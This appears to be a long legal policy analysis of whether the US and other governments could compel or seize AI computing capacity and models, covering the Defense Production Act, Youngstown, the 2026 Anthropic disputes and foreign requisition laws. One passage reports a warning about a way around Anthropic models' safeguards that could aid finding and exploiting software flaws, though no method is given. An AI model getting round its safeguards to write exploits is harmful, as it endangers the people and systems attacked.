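Even if model weights count as a material, a developer that sells only access to its model could refuse an order for a copy of the weights, because suppliers may reject orders for items they do not supply. Whether the Commerce Department could lawfully override that refusal depends on the statute's scope.

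According to Baker, as summarized by Rozenshtein, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe that the government can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. The statute gives this view some support, because the president may compel anyone he finds "capable" of performing a contract, and a company can be capable of supplying things it has never offered for sale. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had meant to require this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

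Rozenshtein adds that the major questions doctrine favors the narrower reading. The doctrine makes courts skeptical when an agency bases a claim to vast power on ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. It has less force against the Defense Production Act than against most statutes, because Congress openly wrote the Act to let presidents direct industry. But the government's position weakens as an order moves further from priority access to an existing product.

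Whether a company must accept rated orders for its serving fleet depends largely on what it has sold in the past two years. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent accelerators to outsiders, so they could hardly refuse on the ground that they do not perform that service. A company that used all its chips for its own products could refuse under the own-use rule, but once it starts renting them out, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it has sold. By renting out Colossus 1, for example, SpaceX probably gave up any claim that computing on that scale is only for its own use.

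For the same reason, a developer's research fleet is better protected than its serving fleet, as long as the developer has never rented it out. A president could order developers to sell inference, which they already do, but would need the contested broad reading to make them hand over research computing they have never offered to anyone. Title I might therefore be least useful for pooling several developers' research computing, even though the earlier estimates showed that this would add far more to a single project than their serving chips would.

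### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The US government is known to have come closest to using Title I on an AI developer in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the department from using its Claude model for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department had originally agreed to those terms. In January, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in a strategy memorandum that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24. According to Rozenshtein, who wrote the next day, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the department's terms by that Friday.

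The department already had access to Claude. It wanted fewer restrictions on what it could do with the model, not more computing. Rozenshtein distinguishes two forms the demand could have taken.

In the milder form, Anthropic would have supplied the same model without the contractual limits. The government could have argued that this was an existing product on new terms, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same. Under the rules for rated orders, however, a company may refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. The Commerce Department could have set that rule aside. The government could also have used the president's power to allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Anthropic would have replied that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

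Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who had earlier analyzed how the Act applies to AI systems, thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open but thought the Act's broad allocation language arguably favored the government.

The more extreme demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the limits from the model itself, which looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government's best textual argument was that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge refused, finding that the government sought a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives courts no independent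 power to compel production, so the Defense Department would have started from a stronger position. But it would also have faced a free speech claim that Apple's case did not settle. Compelled retraining might violate the First Amendment if choices about training a model are editorial choices.

If the department had issued an order, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. The same would apply to a cloud company ordered to give up half its machines, so the government would probably have them, at least briefly, before any judge ruled on whether it was entitled to them.

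No such order is known to have followed. The Defense Department instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Officials have not fully explained this choice in public, but the circumstances suggest some reasons. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government would struggle to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that its product was essential enough to justify compelling access. The department also had other suppliers. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. By September the department was about to move all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic's models, so it probably had little reason to risk a court case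 that might narrow its powers over every other company.

The threat may also have been intended as leverage from the start. Baker has observed that a possible legal power can produce a result through consultation just by being available. The threat evidently did not work on Anthropic, though it may have made other developers more willing to agree.

The demand to Anthropic is only a partial test of a requisition. An order for extra machine time on a cloud company's ordinary terms would avoid most of the grounds for contesting that demand, because the government would be asking for more of an existing service. The same dispute would return if the government wanted to run a developer's model for purposes the developer prohibits. It would therefore be legally easier for the government to take computing capacity than to dictate how the model running on it behaves.

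### How much of a fleet allocation could reach

Priority orders alone could in principle absorb a large part of a serving fleet. Each agency would place its own order, the companies could not refuse these orders to protect unrated customers, and the chatbot would run on whatever capacity remained. Enough rated orders would amount to control of the civilian market and require the president's findings, but neither the statute nor the rules set the percentage of capacity at which this happens.

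Congress provided the allocation power for shortages on that scale. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminum, copper and other critical materials between military and civilian production. Administrations have rarely used it since. Its main modern use was in April 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued an allocation order to keep scarce masks, respirators and gloves in the country. Baker, quoted by Rozenshtein, describes the broad wording as the sort that government lawyers slip into legislation unnoticed.

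The Commerce Department's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. Russia's 10% reserve works this way, and a US official could order the cloud company to reserve 40,000 of its 100,000 accelerators. A directive requires a company to take or stop a particular action. For example, it could require the company to halt free video generation during a cyberattack. An allotment caps the capacity anyone may devote to a given use, and might limit the public chatbot to 30,000 accelerators.

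The statute allows a president to allocate 60% or even 90% of a fleet if he makes the required findings. The department's policy is considerably stricter. It reserves allocation for cases in which priority orders would not secure enough supply, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. It also rules out retail rationing, so officials could not limit each consumer to a daily quota of chatbot questions. Officials must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

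That last requirement would favor spreading a takeover across several developers. In the earlier worked example, the state took 360,000 H100e from a single developer, 60% of its serving fleet. If the five leading developers had about 3 million H100e serving users at the end of 2025, the state could have collected the same amount by taking about 12% from each, and the order would have been much easier to defend in court. But the chips would have been scattered across many sites, so they might have added very little to a large training run. Officials who wanted one big site for training would have to explain why its owner and users should bear nearly the whole burden.

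The Commerce Department could remove these limits by amending its rules, and in urgent circumstances it could do so without waiting for public comment. Courts would then have to decide whether Congress meant to let a president reassign most of an industry that serves more than a billion people. The government could cite the Act's broad text and its use during the Korean War. The companies could answer that wartime officials allocated metals, mostly among factories, and that shutting off a general-purpose service is a different kind of power that Congress should grant clearly. A court would probably be more receptive to the government during a war or a major cyberattack than during a technological race without armed conflict.

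The policy researcher Joel Dodge argued in 2024 for using the Act's powers in another way, to build a public cloud. A rated order to a chipmaker would let such a project get new accelerators ahead of other customers. Companies waiting for deliveries would have to postpone their expansion, but the chatbot's users would keep their existing service. Legally, this is close to ordinary procurement, because chipmakers routinely sell accelerators.

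This approach would be slow and expensive. New chips need buildings, power and installation, so it would not help in an emergency that lasts weeks. Title III of the Act separately provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand industrial capacity, but its funding is small compared with spending on AI computing. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act's programs since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would cover about four months of Anthropic's current spending on computing.

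### An Act near its expiry date

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but most of its powers are due to end on December 11. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, moved that date from September 30, in the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on September 1. The House passed the bill 370 to 48 and President Trump signed it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. No later extension is known.

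If the Act lapsed, the government could not issue new rated orders under Title I. Contracts companies have already accepted should remain in force, because the Act's termination clause preserves existing obligations. A planner who wanted accelerators for January would have to rely on other laws or wait for Congress to renew the Act.

Congress is most likely to pass a longer extension through the annual defense authorization bill. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach the bill to the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. The defense bill appears to have been unfinished in early November, when industry groups were still urging lawmakers to use it to renew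 a cybersecurity law that also expires on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

The House version includes a renewal of the Defense Production Act, which members adopted by voice vote as an amendment from Representative French Hill of Arkansas. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* describes the amendment in one sentence, as a reauthorization, so it is unclear whether the amendment would also change Title I.

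A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August 13. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed amending the defense bill to add the DPA Modernization Act, which is also the name of H.R. 7688. His proposal does not appear among the known floor amendments, although Hill's amendment may have carried some of the same text.

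The best-known change, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, would let the president invoke Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act (the main federal disaster relief law), or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. On that reading, the change would have required the Defense Department to tie its demand to one of these emergencies before it could threaten Anthropic with Title I.

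Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) appears to set a narrower limit. It inserts the list of emergencies into the subsection that already requires findings of scarcity and hardship, which restricts only the use of Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Under a literal reading, the president would need a declared emergency to allocate accelerators across that market, but an agency could still place a rated order for 20,000 of them without one. This reading also fits current practice better, since the Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year and could hardly make a finding of national scarcity for each.

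On either reading, the restraint would be modest in a national emergency, because the president declares it himself. He would have to sign a declaration and show that the takeover addressed the emergency it named. The time limit in Davidson's text might matter more. The government could control civilian distribution for no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that defense needs required it. That would be long enough for nearly any disaster, but perhaps too short for a national research project intended to keep the chips.

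Davidson's text would also delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate", so an order would have to be necessary to the national defense. It would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000 and give agencies a new power to waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. An agency might use that power to remove the rules that now let companies refuse orders for things they do not sell, so AI developers could end up with less protection against an individual order than they have today.

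## Powers to seize data centers in the United States

A rated order leaves the company in charge of its own machines. The government needs a power to seize property before it can put officials in control of a data center, and no current US statute clearly provides that power in peacetime. The existing seizure laws mostly concern factories, and several apply only in wartime or after a company has refused an order. A president who wanted to seize a company's inference servers for AI research in peacetime would probably have to ask Congress first.

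### The power Congress let lapse

Title II of the Defense Production Act gave the government a requisition power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), Congress let that title expire on June 30, 1953, when it renewed only three of the Act's seven titles. Congress repealed Title II in 2009.

Title II would have suited a fleet of inference servers fairly well, because it covered facilities as well as materials and allowed the government to take a facility for temporary use. But in 1952 the government's own lawyers described its seizure procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for a crisis. Reviving the title would therefore give officials the legal authority to seize the machines, but they might not get them in time.

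Congress has explicitly given presidents such powers before. Its 1941 act *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property* covered military equipment and the machinery, tools and materials needed to make, service or operate it. The authority applied only during the emergency President Franklin Roosevelt had declared that May, and it ended by July 1943 even if the emergency continued. No law of this kind mentions computing.

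### What remains

The table lists the main surviving powers. None of them depends on the Defense Production Act, so all would remain available if that Act lapsed on December 11.

| Power | Trigger | What it reaches | Does a data center fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | The president wants prompt delivery for national security, and a supplier refuses or fails to fill the order | Any plant, mine or other facility of that supplier | Partly. The building fits, but machine time may not be an "article" |
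| Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538) | War or imminent war, and a refusal | Plants that make, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies | Poorly |
| Wartime procurement (50 U.S.C. 82) | War | Factories, including buildings used for "any process" | Arguably |
| Communications Act, section 706(c) (47 U.S.C. 606) | A proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency | Radio stations and some navigation devices | No |
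| Communications Act, section 706(d) | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Facilities for wire communication | Doubtful. The network links fit better than the chips |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat mainly from abroad | Property and dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Poorly, if the owner is American |
| Condemnation | Authority and money from Congress | Property taken for a public purpose | Yes, once Congress has acted |

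### Seizing a plant after a refusal

Section 18, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Utilization of industry*, is the most useful of these powers in peacetime because it requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to other agencies. The supplier must give the order the priority the president sets. If the supplier refuses, delivers late, supplies the wrong quality or rejects the price, the president may take immediate possession of its facility and run it to make what the government ordered, but the government must pay rent. Willful refusal is also a felony punishable by up to three years in prison.

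The first obstacle is the size of the order. If it exceeds $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees of both houses and wait for 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may vote to disapprove. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, $25 million would buy the use of the cloud company's whole fleet of 100,000 accelerators for about five days. Using 20,000 accelerators for a month would cost $28.8 million, enough to require the wait. The Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes in 1983, so the disapproval vote is probably invalid, but the notice and waiting requirements might well survive.

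A more serious obstacle is that section 18 covers only "articles or materials", whereas Title I of the Defense Production Act covers services, and a month of machine time looks much more like a service. The government could try to get around this by ordering a finished product, such as the weights of a model trained for the military. A data center can produce weights, and the section counts a facility as capable of production if the owner could readily convert it. But nobody is known to have tested that argument in court, and it would not help an agency that only wanted to run existing models for disaster relief.

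Seizure is also harder when the developer does not own the data center. Section 18 allows the president to seize a facility belonging to the person who refused the order. If the developer refuses to supply its weights, the data center may belong to a cloud company that has not refused any order. Officials would have to place a separate order with the cloud company, which could avoid seizure by complying.

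The Title 10 power works in a similar way but applies only when the country is at war or war is imminent. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* lets the president order "necessary products or materials" and seize a plant whose owner refuses to make them. Congress moved this provision from section 2538 to section 4882, effective January 2022, so older accounts cite the old number. It has no $25 million threshold, which makes it faster to use than section 18. However, it covers only plants that are equipped to manufacture arms, ammunition or necessary supplies, or are readily convertible to that work, and calling an AI model's output a manufactured supply would stretch the ordinary meaning of the term considerably.

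A less familiar wartime law is worded more favorably for the government. Its definition of a factory in the U.S. Code includes a building used for manufacture, assembling, construction "or any process". Read literally, that could include a data center, because it processes data. One clause of the law lets the president "requisition and take over" a factory in time of war, without waiting for its owner to refuse an order. A company would argue that the surrounding words refer to workshops, engine works and shipyards, and that "process" means an industrial one. Congress has not declared war since 1942, so the government might also have to persuade a court that the power applies in an undeclared war.

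The Defense Production Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. In January 1991, shortly before the fighting began, President George H. W. Bush issued Executive Order 12742, which delegated the power to place orders under section 18. The order is evidence that officials turn to these older statutes when the main Act is unavailable, although delegating a power to place orders is a much smaller step than occupying a plant.

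### Communications and condemnation

Section 706 of the Communications Act covers radio and wire facilities separately. The president need only proclaim a national emergency to close radio stations or authorize a department to use or control them. The U.S. Code also extends this power to devices that emit radio waves and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, so a wireless router in a data center would not qualify.

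The wire power could matter more, since requests to a chatbot travel over cables. It requires a proclaimed war or threat of war and expires no later than six months after that condition ends, or sooner if Congress sets an earlier date. The government could argue that a serving fleet is a facility for wire communication because it receives messages and sends answers. A company would probably have the stronger argument, that the fleet mainly computes answers and others carry them to users. The power fits the telecommunications links better, so officials could use it to cut a data center off from the public, but they would need another power to control the chips inside.

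Condemnation, also called eminent domain, is the government's ordinary power to take property for public use and pay for it. It does not require an emergency. Officials need authority from Congress to acquire the property and money to pay for it, and federal law then lets them take title to real estate before a court settles the price. This procedure could work well for a building and its land. Chips in removable racks are less clearly part of the real estate, and a developer's model weights certainly are not. Congress could resolve this by authorizing officials to take the real estate, chips and weights, but that would in effect be a new AI requisition statute.

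### The steel seizure of 1952

If no statute authorizes a seizure, a president might claim authority directly from the Constitution. President Truman tried this during the Korean War. The United Steelworkers had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952, and Truman feared that a stoppage would endanger troops in combat. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States.

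The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court ordered the government to give up the mills on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day. In June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two statutes that allowed seizures, section 18 and Title II. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow seizures in labor disputes. Black held that Truman's constitutional role as commander in chief did not let him take private property to keep production going, and that only Congress could authorize the seizure.

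The government pointed out that earlier presidents had also seized businesses. An appendix to Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion lists several wartime cases in which the seizure order cited no specific statute, including the takeover of the aircraft maker Brewster in April 1942 for poor management and late deliveries. Black answered that even if other presidents had acted without Congress, that did not take away Congress's authority.

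Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion supplies the test that lawyers would apply to a data center. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, and anyone challenging a seizure has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
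3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only if Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had already provided ways to seize a plant that refused government orders, to condemn facilities for the government's needs, and to handle strikes that threatened the general economy, but Truman had used none of them.

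### Occupying a fleet without a statute

Suppose the president declares an emergency because a foreign rival has made a sudden advance in AI. Citing only the Constitution, the president orders officials to enter the cloud company's data centers and turn all 100,000 accelerators over to a national research project.

The government would want to place a data center seizure in the "twilight zone" described in Justice Jackson's Youngstown concurrence, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Its lawyers could argue that Congress has been silent because Title II of the Defense Production Act is no longer in force, Congress has passed no law on seizing computing capacity, and a rule about steelworkers' strikes has nothing to do with AI.

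The company would have a stronger case for the third category. Congress gave presidents a general requisition power, let it expire after three years and later repealed it. It kept several narrower powers, each with conditions such as a war or a refused order. It also kept the priority and allocation powers in Title I, which the government can use to obtain computing without displacing the owner. A president who bypassed all of these would repeat Truman's mistake. A court would probably agree with the company, though this is arguable because letting a power expire is weaker evidence of Congress's will than prohibiting its use outright.

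Justice William Douglas argued in *Youngstown* that a seizure is a taking for which the government must pay, and that only Congress can raise and spend the money. On his view, a president cannot lawfully complete a taking alone, although Congress may ratify a seizure afterward.

The president's legal position would be stronger during an actual attack. Jackson was willing to read the commander-in-chief power very broadly when a president used force against the outside world, and Douglas left open the question of seizures connected with military operations. If hackers abroad were using a particular data center to shut down hospitals, a brief military occupation to stop them might survive in court. Using the same site for a year of research would be much harder to defend. Black would not extend the "theater of war" to cover steel production at home, and research is less directly connected to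 combat than steel production was.

The owner's consent could also keep a seizure out of court. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the government cited Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of a North American Aviation plant as precedent, but Justice Jackson noted that the plant's owners had all but consented, that the plant was under contract to supply the government and that it contained government-owned machinery. A cloud company with large defense contracts might also cooperate, but its consent would not bind a developer renting its machines, and the developer could sue.

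Even a successful suit might come too late to matter. In 1952, the government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure. The owners got back mills that could still make steel, but a research project could use eight weeks on seized accelerators to finish many experiments or even train a model. A judge could return the accelerators but not the computing time, and would have to decide what happened to the results. Courts would therefore have a good reason to act quickly, and an administration would have a reason to seize data centers before its legal authority was settled.

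### The 2026 tariff ruling

A president might prefer to rely on a broadly worded emergency law, even if it fits the situation poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the obvious candidate. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes mainly from abroad, he may "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" the use and transfer of property in which a foreign country or national has any interest.

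President Trump used this Act in 2025 to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight". The Act does not mention tariffs or duties, and no previous president had used it to impose any in its half century.

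The six justices disagreed about the reasoning. Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning from *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. No majority therefore held that courts should demand clear wording in every emergency law.

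The Act's wording would help the government more with a data center than it did with tariffs. It includes both "compel" and "use", so an order to use property in a particular way resembles what Congress wrote. But the Act also requires a foreign interest in the property. An American cloud company serving an American developer might have foreign shareholders or customers, but treating those connections as a reason to take over the company's whole fleet would make the requirement almost meaningless. The lack of precedent would again count against the government, since presidents have mostly used the Act to block assets and restrict dealings.

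The ruling is still imperfect evidence of how the Court would treat a seizure. Much of the reasoning depended on tariffs being taxes, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose. A seizure raises no revenue, though it does commit public money. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Kagan and her colleagues had read other emergency statutes generously, including one behind the cancellation of student debt, and the three dissenters wanted to give the president more room in foreign affairs. Some justices might therefore switch sides in a case about a data center. The ruling makes a seizure based on vague wording riskier, but does not rule it out.

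### Making Anthropic withdraw two models

In June 2026 the government showed that it could cut off public access to an AI service within hours without seizing anything. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, or let any foreign person use them, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

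The reported cause was a security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes public reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that could help users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

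Commerce often sends companies private letters of this type, called "is-informed" letters, about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In this one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department made two new claims: that an AI model is itself an item subject to export controls, and that letting someone use a model remotely counts as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally did not count as an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access to controlled items. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its statutory power.

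The government issued the order quickly and with few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order or its legal basis.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access was due to return on July 1.

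The order was a case of denial, one of the three purposes a takeover might serve. The government did not acquire any accelerators, model weights or engineers' time. Anthropic could have run older models on the idle machines, or used them to increase the compute for its own research.

A license requirement forbids an activity unless the government permits it, so a company can comply by doing nothing. To keep a service running, the state needs authority to command or replace the people who operate the machines, load the weights, fix faults and answer requests. In his steel order, Truman directed Sawyer to operate the mills or arrange for others to do so, but Lutnick's letter contained no equivalent instruction.

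Congress also treated the two powers separately in Section 706, which lists closing a communications facility and using or controlling it as different actions. In 1941 the U.S. Department of Justice advised that Roosevelt could take over the country's radio stations or, if he preferred a lesser step, stop them from sending harmful messages. The power to control a station would naturally include the power to silence it, but the reverse does not follow. The tariff ruling supports this caution, because the Court refused to infer a power to tax imports from a power to ban them, even though a tax is milder.

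The export order gave the government considerable leverage. Officials chose which organizations could use Mythos 5 again first, which came close to allocating a scarce service among its customers. An administration could go further and offer a license in return for priority access to the model, and a company losing revenue every day might accept. But this leverage depends on the company wanting to reopen. If Anthropic had decided to leave both models off, officials could not have used the export controls to turn them back on.

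## Requisition in other countries and of foreign-owned fleets

Several other governments have clearer powers than the US president to take over a private data center. France and China can requisition private facilities under existing laws, and British ministers could give themselves a similar power in an emergency. But these laws do not apply to foreign companies' headquarters abroad, and American companies own many of the leading AI models. A foreign government could therefore seize American-owned accelerators on its territory fairly easily, but might still be unable to run the model that was on them.

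### China's mobilization law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) summarizes the law's purpose as converting "economic and social strength into national defense capabilities".

China's National Defense Mobilization Law allows mobilization on broad grounds. Under the official text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress may decide on full or partial mobilization when a threat arises to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The president then issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may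 take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, while reporting to it.

The 2010 law did not mention development interests. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, notes that the revision leaves the term undefined and argues that the term could cover foreign sanctions or export controls. On that reading, a new American ban on chip sales could in theory justify mobilizing China's own data centers. The Institute for the Study of War, in its *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), also thinks China could use the law short of war, including to mobilize civilian AI companies. These formal steps may matter less than they appear to, because the revision in effect leaves the decision to the Communist Party and Xi Jinping, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026).

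Once mobilization begins, the state can requisition "civil resources". The draft law of April 2026 defined these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use. A data center and its accelerators easily meet this definition. Because it includes property a company merely uses, officials could probably send an order to the developer renting the chips as well as to the cloud company that owns them. Any government at county level or above could issue the order if state reserves could not meet the need in time. It would have to give the company a receipt and return the property after use. If a company refused, officials could force it to comply and fine it.

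The final law also allows expropriation. Kwiatkowski explains that expropriation lets the state keep what it takes, while requisition gives it only temporary use. The title of the law's chapter on civil resources includes both terms, although the Institute for the Study of War describes expropriation as replacing requisition.

The draft's definition of civil resources covers things but not services, so that definition alone would not make engineers run a model. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) reports that telecommunications and cybersecurity companies must perform defense services during mobilization. China licenses cloud computing and data center businesses as telecommunications services, so the duty very probably covers them. The law also requires suppliers of energy, equipment, technology, data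 and software to supply military production and maintenance before other customers, much as an American rated order does.

The provisions on data, emerging technology and priority supply do not mention computing power, but official commentary does. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026), an interview published by the military news site 中国军网, the law professor Li Weihai said the revision extends mobilization to data support, network protection and the scheduling of computing power. Li's comment does not have the force of law, but it suggests that officials see accelerators as something to assign to users in a mobilization. China has for several years been building a national network to send computing jobs between data centers.

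China may also find it easier to obtain an inventory, because companies must answer surveys of "mobilization potential" truthfully and on time in peacetime, and mobilization offices can collect missing information themselves once mobilization begins. These powers may still be slow to work. According to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that China's huge drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, mostly because civilian firms are difficult to mobilize. Moving an AI service to military users could be similarly difficult.

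China must pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses, according to the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (China Daily, 2020). A cloud company could probably claim for damaged machines, but a claim for customers who left during the takeover is less certain. Kwiatkowski finds no exemption for foreign-invested companies.

### Britain, France and the European Union

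Part 2 of the United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the King make temporary emergency regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister may make them instead if waiting for the King would cause serious harm. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or consist of war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. The regulations must also be urgently needed and proportionate, and existing law must be inadequate.

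The regulations may provide for property to be requisitioned or confiscated "with or without compensation". They may also require people or companies to perform functions, which could include keeping an AI service running. The Act does not mention computing, but this matters little because emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The power to take property without compensation is limited because the regulations must comply with human rights law, which protects property.

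The Act suits a short emergency better than a research project. Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would qualify as an emergency, but a rival country's progress in AI probably would not unless it came with a war or an imminent attack. Ministers have also been reluctant to use Part 2, and relied on other laws even during the coronavirus pandemic.

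French law is better suited to computing because the requisition rules in its defense code, which Parliament rewrote in 2023, now expressly cover people, companies, goods and services. The council of ministers may order a requisition by decree to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities, population, territory or institutions, or to meet France's international defense commitments. In urgent cases the prime minister may act alone to protect national defense. The government could therefore requisition accelerators, a working model and the company's help in running it. France traditionally compensates for direct and certain material losses, so a company might recover its costs but not all the profit it would have made.

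The word "foreseeable" would let French ministers act before an attack. They could argue that France needed a national AI project to prepare for an attack, but they would still have to show that seizing a commercial fleet was necessary and that less drastic measures would not work in time.

The European Union's power is much weaker. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that has applied since May 2026, lets the Council, which represents the member governments, declare an emergency when a crisis severely disrupts the single market. The European Commission may then send companies priority-rated requests for scarce crisis-relevant goods at a fair and reasonable price. Unlike with an American rated order, a company may refuse if it explains why. If it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts.

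The rules on these requests cover producing and supplying goods, so they are poorly suited to computing time. The regulation also excludes semiconductors, for which the EU has separate crisis powers under its 2023 Chips Act. Those powers might speed up deliveries of new chips but would not redirect installed ones. The EU leaves national security to its member states, so a military takeover of a European data center would need a basis in national law.

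| | Trigger | Who decides | Does it reach computing? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Threat to sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests | Standing Committee; the State Council and Central Military Commission in urgent cases | Yes for facilities and equipment, probably for services | Fair and reasonable compensation |
| United Kingdom | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | King in Council, or a senior minister | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | Set by the regulations, within human rights law |
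| France | Present or foreseeable threat to essential national interests | Council of ministers, or the prime minister in urgent cases | Yes, including services | Direct material losses |
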